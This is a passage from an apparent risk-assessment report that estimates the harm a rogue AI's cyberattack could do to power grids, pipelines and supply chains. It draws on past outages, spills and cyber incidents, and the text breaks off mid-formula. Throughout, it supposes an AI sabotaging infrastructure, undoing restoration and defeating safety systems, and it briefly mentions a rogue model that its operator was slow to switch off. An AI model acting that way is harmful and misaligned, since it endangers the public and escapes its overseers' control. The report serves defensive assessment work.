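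Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says that all its substations had power by 4 a.m. and that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. The outage therefore lasted about 15.5 hours if measured until the substations had power, or 18.5 hours if measured until demand was restored. The second figure is better for estimating losses because customers keep losing electricity until their own power returns. If supply returned at a steady rate over those 18.5 hours, Spain lost the equivalent of about nine hours of normal supply.

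That recovery depended on computers and telephone lines the engineers could trust. After a cyberattack, engineers would have to check whether an intruder was still in the control system before using it to reconnect a city.

### The gas and electricity loop in Texas

Many power stations burn gas, and the equipment that extracts, processes and transports gas needs electricity. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation from the US energy regulator, warns that this two-way dependency needs careful planning, especially in cold weather. In February 2021, a severe freeze in Texas disabled both the gas and electricity industries.

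FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry report, says more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages. As generators failed on the night of 15 February, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the whole grid. It cut off enough customers in time, which FirstEnergy had failed to do in 2003.

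Some of those customers were gas producers, because most of the gas facilities the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of sites to protect from load shedding. Less gas then reached the power stations. This sounds like a runaway loop, but the inquiry's figures suggest that it was fairly weak:

- Loss of power caused between 21.5% and 23.5% of the fall in gas production (the inquiry gives both figures).
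- Gas supply problems caused 27.3% of the generator failures.

Multiplying the two shares gives about 0.06. In the inoperability model, this means the loop made generation losses only about 6% larger than they would have been if power cuts had not affected gas. The figure is rough because it counts generator failures rather than megawatts lost. It may also be too high, because the weather caused some of the power cuts at gas facilities. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% had them before any load shedding began.

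A cyberattack in mild weather could produce a stronger feedback loop between power and gas losses than the Texas freeze did. Many Texas wells had already frozen, so losing power made no difference to them. An attack that cut power to working wells would stop their gas.

ERCOT's load shedding lasted nearly three days and disconnected 14% to 28% of demand on the first two days. If the cuts averaged a fifth of demand over the whole period, Texas lost the equivalent of about 14 hours of normal supply, more than Spain did in a total blackout. The outages were also unevenly spread. Operators wanted to rotate them so that nobody was without power for long, but they had to spare hospitals and other critical sites and keep a quarter of demand in reserve for automatic load shedding, which left too few neighbourhoods to share the cuts.

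The same cold spell led two neighbouring grids to cut customers off, but only for hours. One of them, MISO, imported nearly 13,000 MW at the peak, while ERCOT could import just over 1,000 MW. Estimates should therefore assume that the same damage causes a longer outage on a grid with few outside connections. Losses can also continue after power returns. Texas refineries and petrochemical plants produced half as much in February as in January, and analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas expected the effects on supply chains to last until the end of the year.

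### The attacks on Ukraine and Poland

Cyberattacks on power grids have so far done much less damage than these accidents. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to everyone within about six hours. The attackers had also disabled remote-control equipment, so staff ran parts of the network by hand for months. An assessor should record both how long customers lost power and how long the distributors lost remote control, because faults take longer to contain without it. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

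A wider attack hit Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, lists the targets as more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. It says the attackers' only aim was destruction. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted communications but did not interrupt electricity generation or heating.

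The Polish farms kept running after losing contact with their control rooms, which supports the more optimistic of the network models. However, the public record of such attacks is incomplete. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed an attack that December on a second heat and power plant only in August, after an investigation of more than three months. An assessor who relies on published cases will probably undercount attacks, especially those that did not interrupt anyone's supply.

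The two campaigns show that attackers can get into energy companies' systems, and even destroy some equipment, yet cause only a short outage or none. People directed both campaigns, so they don't show what a rogue AI could do.

### Colonial Pipeline and panic buying

Early on 7 May 2021, staff at Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on the company's office network. Its pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company had no evidence that the attackers had reached the equipment that runs the pipeline, but it shut the pipeline down in little more than an hour to keep the attack from spreading to that equipment. It restarted the pipeline on the evening of 12 May.

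Losing 45% of supply for five and a half days is equivalent to losing about 2.5 days of the region's normal consumption. Fuel already in storage could have covered much of that, but drivers rushed to fill their tanks. GasBuddy, a company that tracks fuel prices, reported that demand in five southeastern states on 10 May was about 40% higher than a week earlier. At the peak, it counted roughly 16,000 filling stations without fuel. Some were in Florida, although most of that state's fuel arrives by sea.

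Suppose that a full tank lasts an average driver 10 days and that the average car is normally half full. If panic buying raises that average to three-quarters, drivers take an extra quarter of a tank each, or 2.5 days of normal consumption, which is as much as the shutdown itself took away. This extra fuel is still in people's cars, and they will buy less later. An assessor should therefore include it when estimating shortages at filling stations during the panic, but exclude it from the total supply lost.

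Colonial is the best precedent for the pipeline in the four-country scenario. It also suggests that the delay might be about the same without criminals to negotiate with. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, but the decryption tool it received was so slow that the company also relied on its own backups.

### Outages that destroy equipment

An attack that destroys equipment requires a different kind of estimate. The worst case is probably the loss of large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. Manufacturers often build them to order. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, estimated that the wait for one in 2024 was 80 to 210 weeks.

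Attackers can damage machinery through its controls. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator with remote commands. But the engineers had planned the attack on a single machine they knew well. No known cyberattack has destroyed enough grid equipment to cause a blackout lasting weeks.

Damaged equipment does not always interrupt supply. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Repairs took nearly a month, but the grid operator rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. An assessor therefore has to estimate how much demand the remaining equipment can't serve, and at what times.

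An estimate of lost electricity should count only the shortfall in hours when demand exceeds supply. Suppose an attack destroys a transformer in a region where demand peaks at 1,000 MW, limiting supply to 900 MW for 80 weeks. If demand exceeds 900 MW only in the busiest 5% of hours, by an average of 50 MW, the loss is 33,600 megawatt-hours (MWh), about twice the loss from a total blackout lasting 16 hours at peak demand. Multiplying 100 MW by 80 weeks would overstate the loss as 1,344,000 MWh, 84 times that of the blackout. The operator can also warn customers about these shortages in advance, which makes each hour less harmful.

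If the attack destroyed so many transformers that supply could not meet even the lowest demand, the shortage would last day and night until replacements arrived. In that case, the energy loss could be far larger than in any of the accidents described above.

### What determines the duration

The length of an outage depends partly on whether staff can run the equipment by hand. Ukrainian crews could, and Colonial ran one section of its pipeline manually for a time. But the number of crews limits how quickly they can restore service. At one of the Ukrainian distributors, the attack disconnected 30 substations. If 10 crews can each restore one substation an hour, they need three hours to restore 30 substations and 30 hours to restore 300. Highly automated companies may also have few staff who have ever run the equipment by hand.

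*Are spare parts available?* A company can often borrow a controller or pump motor from another. If a campaign breaks the same model at many companies at once, they will all need the same spares from the same manufacturer, and the last company in the queue may wait much longer than any past case suggests.

In the dependency map, filling stations have three days of fuel in storage. If the pipeline stops for five days, they have no fuel for the last two. If drivers buy 40% more than usual, the stock lasts only 2.1 days and the shortage grows to almost three days. The same calculation applies to power stations and backup generators.

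*Will the attacker return?* Suppose each attempt at restoration takes a fixed time, and there is a chance p that the attacker undoes it. The average total is then

total time = time for one attempt ÷ (1 − p)

An 18.5-hour restoration takes 37 hours on average if the attacker undoes half the attempts, and more than 92 hours if it undoes four-fifths. The formula assumes that the defenders learn nothing from each failure, so it probably overstates long delays. But companies may wait before restarting if they fear the attacker will return, as Colonial did. With a rogue AI, the delay would depend heavily on how soon its operator recognised the problem and switched it off. OpenAI was slow to do this in the Hugging Face attack.

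The table applies these calculations to the four-country scenario. The partial-outage figures are invented, and the pipeline figures assume that it supplies the same share of its region's fuel as Colonial does.

| What happens | Share of supply missing | Time | Normal supply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator can't monitor its network, but no other fault occurs | None | None | None |
| Attacker cuts off part of the grid, and crews restore it by hand | 20% | 6 hours | About 1 hour |
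| A cascade blacks out the whole grid, which recovers as Spain's did | 100% at first, then falling steadily | 18.5 hours | About 9 hours |
| The same cascade, but the attacker undoes half the attempts at restoration | 100% until the last attempt | 37 hours on average | About 28 hours |
| Pipeline company shuts down as a precaution | 45% | 5.5 days | About 2.5 days, before using stored fuel |

The case in the fourth row has no precedent, and its value of p is a guess. An assessor should therefore show the result for several values of p instead of choosing one.

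## Estimating the risk and size of oil spills

The pipeline company in the four-country scenario shuts down as a precaution, which cuts off its customers' fuel without spilling any oil. Oil escapes only if something also breaks the pipe, tank or hull that holds it. An assessor therefore has to estimate the chance of a breach and, separately, how much oil would escape before anyone stopped it. A cyberattack could affect both, but accidents provide much better evidence about the amount than about the chance of a breach.

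### Why stopping oil is easier than releasing it

Control room staff keep the pressure in a pipeline within limits by running pumps and adjusting valves. If they fail, other safeguards remain. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high and diverts liquid into a tank. It often works by a spring, so it needs no computer. A safety instrumented system is separate equipment with its own sensors, controller, and valves or switches. When a sensor reading passes a set limit, the controller uses the valves or switches to shut the process down safely, without waiting for the control room. Engineers usually design the system so that a power failure or a broken wire also causes a shutdown.

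An intruder who crashes computers at random will therefore probably stop the oil. For high pressure to cause a spill, several safeguards have to fail together. Suppose that when pressure rises dangerously, operators miss it 1 time in 10, the safety system fails 1 time in 100, and so does the relief valve. If these failures are independent, all three happen together in

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

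or 1 case in 100,000. If an intruder has blinded the operators and disabled the safety system, only the relief valve is left, and the figure rises to 1 in 100. The pipe must then also be weak enough to break. These probabilities are invented, but they show why an assessor should ask which safeguards an intruder could disable from the same network.

In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, in an intrusion now known as Triton. The controllers went into a safe state and shut the plant down, with no reported explosion or leak. The attackers seem to have triggered the shutdown by mistake, so a more careful intruder might have stayed hidden for longer.

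The best-known claim that hackers caused an oil spill is doubtful. In August 2008, an explosion in eastern Turkey closed the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan pipeline for about three weeks. The PKK, a Kurdish militant group, said it had bombed the line. In 2014, Bloomberg News reported, citing unnamed sources, that attackers had tampered with the pipeline's controls and alarms. The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung published evidence against that account in 2015, and Robert Lee of Dragos also rejected it. The explosion is therefore not a reliable precedent for a cyberattack.

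### Bellingham, 1999

Several things had to go wrong before a computer failure could contribute to the Olympic pipeline spill in Washington State. According to *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington* (2002), the US National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation, a construction crew's digging machinery gouged the pipe years before the spill. Inspection tools later detected signs of damage, but the company did not dig down to look. It also installed a wrongly configured relief valve at a new terminal.

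At about 3 p.m. on 10 June 1999, an employee added records to the database of the pipeline's control system while it was running. Soon afterwards, the system stopped responding properly. A controller tried to start a pump to relieve rising pressure, but the command failed. A valve at the terminal then closed automatically, the pressure behind it jumped, and at 3:28 p.m. the pipe broke where the machinery had damaged it.

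The pressure at the break was about 1,433 pounds per square inch, just below the permitted maximum of 1,440. The NTSB concluded that an undamaged pipe would probably have withstood it, and that the controller could probably have prevented the surge if the computers had kept working. The same valve had closed 41 times in the previous six months without breaking the pipe. The computer failure was therefore dangerous mainly because it coincided with the other faults.

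It also left the controller with no clear sign of a rupture, so he restarted the pumps at 4:16 with his supervisor's approval. Leak detection software issued an alert 13 minutes later, at about the time an off-duty employee rang to say that he could smell petrol. The controller had closed the valves on either side of the rupture by 4:34. The line had lost 5,638 barrels, and the company estimated that the restart caused about a third of that loss, or 1,890 barrels.

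The petrol caught fire at about 5 p.m. and burned along some 1.5 miles of creek. Two boys and a young man died. The fire also damaged the city's water treatment plant, and workers had to build temporary facilities to keep water flowing to about 30,000 customers.

Investigators found no evidence of an intrusion, though the control system had no firewall, accepted dial-in connections and gave every user the same login. A rogue AI could make a control system just as unresponsive, but it would cause a similar accident only if the line already had a weak pipe and a faulty safeguard, or if the AI could also defeat working safeguards.

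### Michigan, 2010

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, Line 6B, a crude oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge, broke near Marshall, Michigan. Cracks had grown in corroded metal until the pipe failed, according to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). The control system worked, and alarms appeared in the Edmonton control room within seconds, but staff misunderstood them.

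Staff had begun stopping the line three minutes earlier for a planned ten-hour shutdown, and they blamed the alarms on column separation, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that is not completely full. That was a poor explanation for a fairly flat stretch of pipe, but staff still accepted it after two changes of shift. They started the line at 4:04 a.m. and pumped for about an hour. By then, oil was entering the pipe at roughly 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only about 71,000 gallons in total. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking". An analyst called the leak alarm false, a supervisor suggested trying again, and staff pumped for another half hour from 7:20.

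Local people noticed a smell sooner, and the first emergency call came at 9:25 p.m., three and a half hours after the break. Firefighters could not find the source, and nobody connected the calls with the pipeline. The next morning, a regional manager took the lack of calls to Enbridge as evidence against a leak. At 11:17 a.m., an employee of a local utility called the control room to report oil in a creek. Enbridge closed the nearest remotely controlled valves one minute later.

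The break released 843,444 gallons, or about 20,000 barrels. The two restarts accounted for 81% of that, so without them the spill would have been at most about 3,800 barrels. The National Energy Board, Canada's energy regulator at the time, also faulted Enbridge for repeatedly misreading alarms and not following its own procedures.

In 2005, the NTSB studied 13 accidents on pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, and found that controllers had been slow to recognise the leak in ten of them. The sample contains only accidents serious enough to investigate, so assessors can't use it to estimate how often controllers miss an ordinary leak.

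An AI attacker might not need to hide every alarm to cause a similar delay, because staff who know an intruder has been in the system may also dismiss a true alarm as false. People outside the control room raised the alarm in both accidents, and an intruder can't hide the smell of oil. This suggests that a large leak near a town would go unnoticed for hours rather than weeks. A leak in a remote area or under the sea could last longer.

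### Calculating the volume

US pipeline companies have to estimate a "worst case discharge" in their emergency plans. eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, defines this as the largest foreseeable discharge of oil in adverse weather. The main formula, in rule 49 CFR 194.105 as reproduced by FindLaw, is

worst case = (release time + shutdown time) × maximum flow rate + drainage

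Drainage is the oil that runs out of the broken section after the pumps stop. Chan Robles' *49 C.F.R. Subpart B*, a reprint of the rule, adds two alternatives: the largest past spill, adjusted for later improvements, and the capacity of the largest storage tank, adjusted for the barriers around it. The company must use the largest of the three volumes.

A hypothetical pipeline carries 2,500 barrels an hour and could drain 8,900 barrels after a break. The time in the table is the release time plus the shutdown time.

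| Time pumping into the break | Pumped out | Drained out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 625 barrels | 8,900 barrels | About 9,500 barrels |
| 1.5 hours | 3,750 barrels | 8,900 barrels | About 12,700 barrels |
| 17 hours | 42,500 barrels | 8,900 barrels | 51,400 barrels |

If staff react quickly, almost all the spilled oil comes from drainage, so even a perfect response from the control room can't prevent a sizeable spill. The longest case spills more than five times as much oil as the shortest because the pumps keep running.

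The middle row resembles the Michigan spill, where 17 hours passed before anyone found the leak but the pumps ran for only an hour and a half. Enbridge's plan assumed staff would take eight minutes to recognise a leak and close the valves. Eight minutes of pumping at the line's full design capacity is 70,000 gallons, about 6% of the plan's worst case of 1,111,152 gallons. If staff had pumped at that capacity for all 17 hours, the plan's formula would give almost 10 million gallons, about 12 times the real spill. An assessor should therefore estimate how long the pumps would run, which may be much shorter than the time before anyone finds the leak.

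Drainage also depends on how quickly someone can close the valves on either side of the break. After the Bellingham accident, Olympic converted a hand-operated valve elsewhere on its line to remote control. Its consultants calculated that this cut the possible drainage at one point from 7,733 barrels to 2,461. But during a cyberattack, the company might lose remote control and have to send someone to close such a valve, so the assessor should calculate drainage both with and without remote control.

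### Ships and false positions

A large tanker can carry far more oil than any of these pipelines spilled. On 17 June 2025, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided and caught fire in the Gulf of Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. FreightWaves' *‘Dark fleet’ tanker collision sparks fire near Strait of Hormuz* reports that Front Eagle was carrying 2 million barrels of Iraqi crude, about 100 times the volume of the Michigan spill, while Adalynn had no cargo.

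Iran and Israel were exchanging missiles at the time of the collision, and interference was disrupting satellite navigation in the region. Lloyd's List reports that a British maritime monitor had warned of increased interference the day before, and that Front Eagle's tracking signal had been somewhat disrupted on 15 June. But the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates thought one ship had probably misjudged its course, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). The ministry called its information preliminary and did not link the collision to the interference. Front Eagle's owner also called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict.

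*GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding*, an article in the satellite navigation trade magazine Inside GNSS, gives more weight to the interference. Tracking data show the ships turning towards each other just before they collided, and the article argues that faulty position information must have added to the crews' workload, whether or not it was a main cause. The tracking data are weak evidence, because ships' tracking systems normally take their positions from the same satellite signals. The article also mentions the May 2025 grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia, which people had blamed on interference.

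The ministry reported no spill, but Greenpeace said satellite images showed a plume of oil covering up to 1,500 hectares (Levin, 2025). Converting that area into barrels requires knowing how thick the oil is, and a film on the sea can be extremely thin.

Interference may therefore have contributed to the collision, but this has not been demonstrated. The case is only partly relevant to a rogue AI, because jamming satellite signals requires a radio transmitter within range of the ship as well as any access to computer networks. Even when the signals are jammed, a crew can still use radar and look out of the window.

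For a severe case, an assessor could assume that a collision breaks open one tank instead of emptying the ship. A tanker of Front Eagle's size typically has around 15 cargo tanks. If 2 million barrels are split equally among them, each tank holds about 130,000, more than six times the Michigan spill.

### How the harm spreads

The cost of a spill depends heavily on where the oil goes. The criteria in US rules therefore include whether a pipeline's oil could reach public drinking-water intakes within five miles or environmentally sensitive areas within one mile, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations.

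In Michigan, health officials told people with private wells near the water to stop drinking from them, banned the use of river water for irrigation and livestock, and warned people not to eat the fish. Some of the heavy crude sank, and the following spring it still covered more than 200 acres of riverbed. Most of the river did not reopen for recreation until June 2012, almost two years after the break. The pipeline in the scenario carries petrol and diesel. Because petrol evaporates and burns more readily than heavy crude, a spill from that pipeline might cost less to clean up but be more likely to kill people.

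Even a fairly small spill at sea can close ports and fisheries. In March 2014, about 4,000 barrels of fuel oil from a damaged barge closed the Houston Ship Channel, one of the busiest waterways in the United States, for about three days. On the Gulf coast of Arabia, where several countries get most of their drinking water from desalination, a large spill could also force the plants to stop taking in seawater.

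The usual benchmark for cost is the Deepwater Horizon spill, which began when a drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. A US court later found that 3.19 million barrels of oil had entered the sea over 87 days. At the worst point, the authorities closed more than a third of the Gulf's US federal waters to fishing. BP, which operated the well, put its costs at about $65 billion by 2018.

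| Spill | Oil lost | Cost and what it covers | Cost per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellingham | 5,638 barrels | At least $45 million, property damage | About $8,000 |
| Michigan | About 20,000 barrels | $767 million, response and clean-up to October 2011 | About $38,000 |
| Deepwater Horizon | 3.19 million barrels | About $65 billion, clean-up, compensation and penalties | About $20,000 |

The costs per barrel are not strictly comparable because they cover different things. The Bellingham figure leaves out fines and lawsuits, which the NTSB thought could raise the total to hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2012, AP reported that investigators thought the Michigan spill was probably the most expensive onshore spill in US history, though it was not the largest. At a rough range of $8,000 to $38,000 a barrel, the invented pipeline's 15-minute spill would cost about $80 million to $360 million,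 and its 17-hour spill about $410 million to $2 billion.

The company's losses are a poor guide to these totals. Enbridge lost $13.2 million in revenue and spent $2.7 million replacing the broken section of pipe, which together equal about 2% of what it spent on the response.

Clean-up crews are another shared dependency. In Michigan, the first responders were four local Enbridge employees, who did not know how large the spill was and laid floating barriers unsuited to fast water. One of the two main contractors in Enbridge's plan sent 20 people, who drove 10 to 11 hours to get there. The other contractor's crews arrived up to three days after Enbridge learned of the spill. Several pipeline companies may list the same contractors, so plans that look adequate individually can prove inadequate if two companies need the crews on the same day. The US pipeline regulator was unlikely to notice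 this overlap, since it had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time employees to oversee 450 plans.

### Could several spills happen at once?

Several pipelines could stop at once because they share software, but sharing software does not give them all weak pipes. Suppose a campaign disrupts 20 pipelines and each has a 1% chance of a major spill as a result. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one spill is

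1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

and the probability of two or more is only 1.7%. If the chance for each pipeline is 5%, the figures rise to 64% and 26%. Nobody knows the right percentage. Bellingham and Triton suggest that it is low where safeguards work, but it could be much higher if many of the pipelines have the same safety controllers and an attacker can disable them all.

A campaign could also worsen spills that it did not cause. US companies report about one leak of oil or another hazardous liquid a day, most of them small. If a campaign disabled leak detection on a tenth of the network for a week, on average fewer than one leak would start there in that time. A leak could become large if staff trusted false readings and kept pumping. If they shut the line down as soon as they doubted the readings, as the company in the scenario does, only the oil draining from the line would spill after that.

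Interference with navigation could affect many ships at once, so it could cause several collisions in a crowded strait. Still, many ships sailed through the interference of June 2025, and only one pair of tankers is known to have collided in the area that month.

One major spill is therefore a reasonable severe case for the four-country scenario, and two or more belong in a separate extreme case. In both cases, the assessor should allow for a slow clean-up. The attack may also have disrupted the telephones, fuel supplies and payments that crews need, and help from abroad may take days to arrive. A spill that would cost $360 million if crews arrived the same evening could cost far more if the oil reached a water intake before the crews arrived.

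## Tracing losses through supply chains and across borders

In the four-country scenario, firms in countries that suffered no intrusion are waiting for payments and deliveries by the afternoon of the attack. Their losses are harder to estimate than the damage from an outage or a spill, because few of them will report a loss and many will not know its cause. An assessor has to work out how the damage reaches these firms, whether they can replace what they are missing, and how long that takes.

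### Five routes across a border

| Route | How the damage crosses | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Shared software | Machines in several countries run the same faulty or infected program | Minutes to hours |
| Traded inputs | A factory abroad runs out of a part or a fuel | When stocks run out, often after days or weeks |
| Power and gas links | A failure changes the flow into a neighbouring country's network | Seconds for electricity, hours or days for gas |
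| Funding markets | Lenders abroad want their money back, or forced selling lowers prices in several countries | Often by the next morning |
| Export bans | A government keeps scarce goods at home | Days |

Unlike the other routes, export bans are imposed by governments on purpose, often to protect their own citizens. In 2022, Indonesia stopped exporting palm oil for more than three weeks to lower the price of cooking oil at home. Such bans can make a small shortage much larger for other countries. Suppose an attack removes 3% of the fuel that importing countries buy. If exporters that supply another 10% then keep their fuel for their own drivers, the importers lose 13% of their supply.

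Governments can also restrict access to AI models that defenders might need during an attack. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a US directive of June 2026 that required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski think dependence on foreign models is more of a future danger than a present one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. But a government would have a strong reason to issue a similar order if a model developed in its country went rogue, and foreign companies that used the same model for defence would lose it during the campaign.

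### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware to cripple Ukrainian organisations. It entered through accounting software that companies in Ukraine used to report their taxes, and spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its makers had not designed it to keep track of the decryption codes, so victims could not recover their data by paying.

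*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. Together they reported costs of $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million and could not fill orders for some vaccines. FedEx lost $400 million, mostly at a European delivery subsidiary whose customers still had delays six weeks later. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. Its staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and its volume fell by only 20% because they did the rest of the work by hand. Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* puts the damage from the whole attack at an estimated $10 billion.

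Crosignani and colleagues then looked for losses at 233 companies that bought from the eight. They compared each customer's profits before and after the attack with those of firms of similar size in the same country and industry that bought from none of the eight. The customers' annual operating profits as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the other firms, about a quarter of what the median firm earned. The economists put the customers' loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies had lost.

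They call the figure conservative, but it is also imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, so the customers' losses could have been smaller than the direct losses or nearly eight times as large. The method could also overstate the loss to the world economy. If a customer could not ship its goods and a rival made the sale instead, the rival's gain would widen the measured gap without making the world poorer.

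Losses depended heavily on how many alternative suppliers a customer had. Customers with one to four suppliers in the affected company's industry lost 2.9 percentage points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant effect on the customers' own customers, or on firms that sold to the eight companies.

Customers got through the disruption by spending cash and drawing on bank credit lines. Their banks judged them riskier and so charged higher interest, but the customers did not have to cut jobs or investment. At the time, the economy was growing and the banks were working normally. In the four-country scenario, the same campaign has disrupted payments and unsettled lenders, so a company might need to borrow on a day when its bank cannot or will not lend.

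Some losses also came later. Within six months, the customers had formed about 13% to 15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than comparable firms. In 2018, they became more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them. Loss estimates that stop when the computers are running again would leave out this lost business, although most of it presumably went to competitors.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

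In late August 2025, a cyber attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) harmed both the company and its suppliers. JLR shut down its IT systems, and its UK factories stopped production for five weeks from 1 September. CIR Magazine's *Cyber attack halts production at Jaguar Land Rover* reports that the attack also affected operations in Slovakia, Brazil and India.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit that estimates the cost of cyber incidents, put the UK's loss from the JLR hack at £1.9 billion, with more than 5,000 UK organisations affected. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* (2025), the vast majority of the loss came from lost output at JLR and its suppliers. Five weeks of lost production is hard to make up, whereas manufacturers could often make up a day lost to the CrowdStrike outage the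 following week.

The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that the CMC expected JLR to bear more than half of the cost. That leaves less than £950 million for the other organisations, or under £190,000 each on average. Individual losses differed widely between, for example, a parts maker with no other customer and a dealer whose computer system was down now and then.

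The CMC modelled its estimate, which ranges from £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and published it in October, while JLR was still restarting production. JLR's accounts offer a rough check. ComplexDiscovery reports that revenue for the quarter was £4.9 billion, down 24% from a year earlier, a fall of about £1.5 billion. That makes a loss in the CMC's range plausible, but revenue is a different measure, which includes sales abroad and can fall for reasons other than an attack.

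JLR's suppliers also had to wait for money they had already earned. More than three weeks after production stopped, Jaguar Land Rover said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it was still working to clear a backlog of payments to them. The British government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to JLR that autumn to help its supply chain.

In the NotPetya study, customers lost four times as much as the companies hit, and suppliers lost nothing measurable. In the JLR case, all the other firms together lost less than JLR did, and suppliers were among the main victims. Part of the difference probably comes from what the companies sell. Thousands of businesses rely on Maersk and FedEx to deliver their goods, whereas JLR sells finished cars, and a driver loses little by waiting for one. The suppliers in the NotPetya study were also mostly large listed firms that could sell to someone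 else, while many firms that make parts for one carmaker cannot.

An assessor should therefore not apply the same multiplier to every victim. The payment processor in the scenario is more like Maersk. Shops need the processor to sell to anyone without cash, so most of the loss would fall on its customers.

### The Japanese earthquake of 2011

The best evidence on how far such losses can spread comes from the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 and caused the nuclear accident at Fukushima. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used the disaster to measure the effect of supply chains because it directly damaged only a small part of the economy. The four worst-affected prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output, and their growth rate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a fall in national growth of about 0.1 percentage points, but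 the actual fall was about four times as large.

That gap could have had other causes, so the researchers looked for the effect in individual firms. They used a credit-reporting agency's data on the suppliers and customers of about half of all Japanese firms. They identified 20,861 firms in the disaster area and counted how many links separated every other firm from them. They then compared the sales growth of closely linked firms with that of firms more links away.

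| Link to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Bought from them | 3.8 |
| Sold to them | 3.1 |
| Bought from their customers | 2.8 |
| Sold to their suppliers | 2.1 |

Firms more than two links away had smaller losses. Carvalho and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. When they removed the links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the estimate fell to 0.21 points, so supply chains accounted for a little over half of the damage.

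This result conflicts with the NotPetya study, which found no loss beyond direct customers. The Japanese data covered about 750,000 firms, most of them small, so the researchers could detect weaker effects. The damage in Japan also lasted longer, because the tsunami had destroyed buildings and machinery, while most of NotPetya's victims were working again within weeks. A power shortage may have added to the losses, as the government ordered large electricity users in two regions to cut their use by 15% that summer. However, the data included only firms that reported sales in all three years of the study, so some firms that closed would be missing.

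The earthquake also reduced output in the United States. Carvalho and colleagues cite work by Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, who found that output at the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies fell sharply in the months after the earthquake. Their factories were undamaged but could not get parts from Japan.

Losses also depend on where a shock starts. The average firm in the Japanese data had about five suppliers, but each of the 100 best-connected firms had more than 4,000. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that a severe earthquake in Tokai, a centre of Japanese manufacturing, could reduce growth by up to 2.17 percentage points, more than four times the effect of the 2011 disaster. A rogue AI could have a similar effect by disabling a well-connected company, even without knowing how many others depended on it.

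### Why a cheap input can cause a large loss

Economists have a simple rule for estimating what the failure of one producer does to an economy. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy,

% change in total output = producer's sales as a share of GDP × % change in its productivity

If oil producers' sales equal 2% of GDP and they become 1% less productive, total output falls by 0.02%. The loss depends only on those two numbers, not on who buys the oil or what they use it for. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that this rule depends on perfect competition, in which the price of a good reflects its value to every user.

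Hulten's theorem works only for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity generation each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that losing a large part of either would do the same damage. But losing electricity would do more damage, because most of its users have no alternative, while most of Walmart's customers could shop elsewhere.

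The missing factor is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily users can replace a missing input with another. Take an input worth 4% of output whose supply falls by 30%, while everything else stays the same. A standard formula gives the output that remains, as a share of normal:

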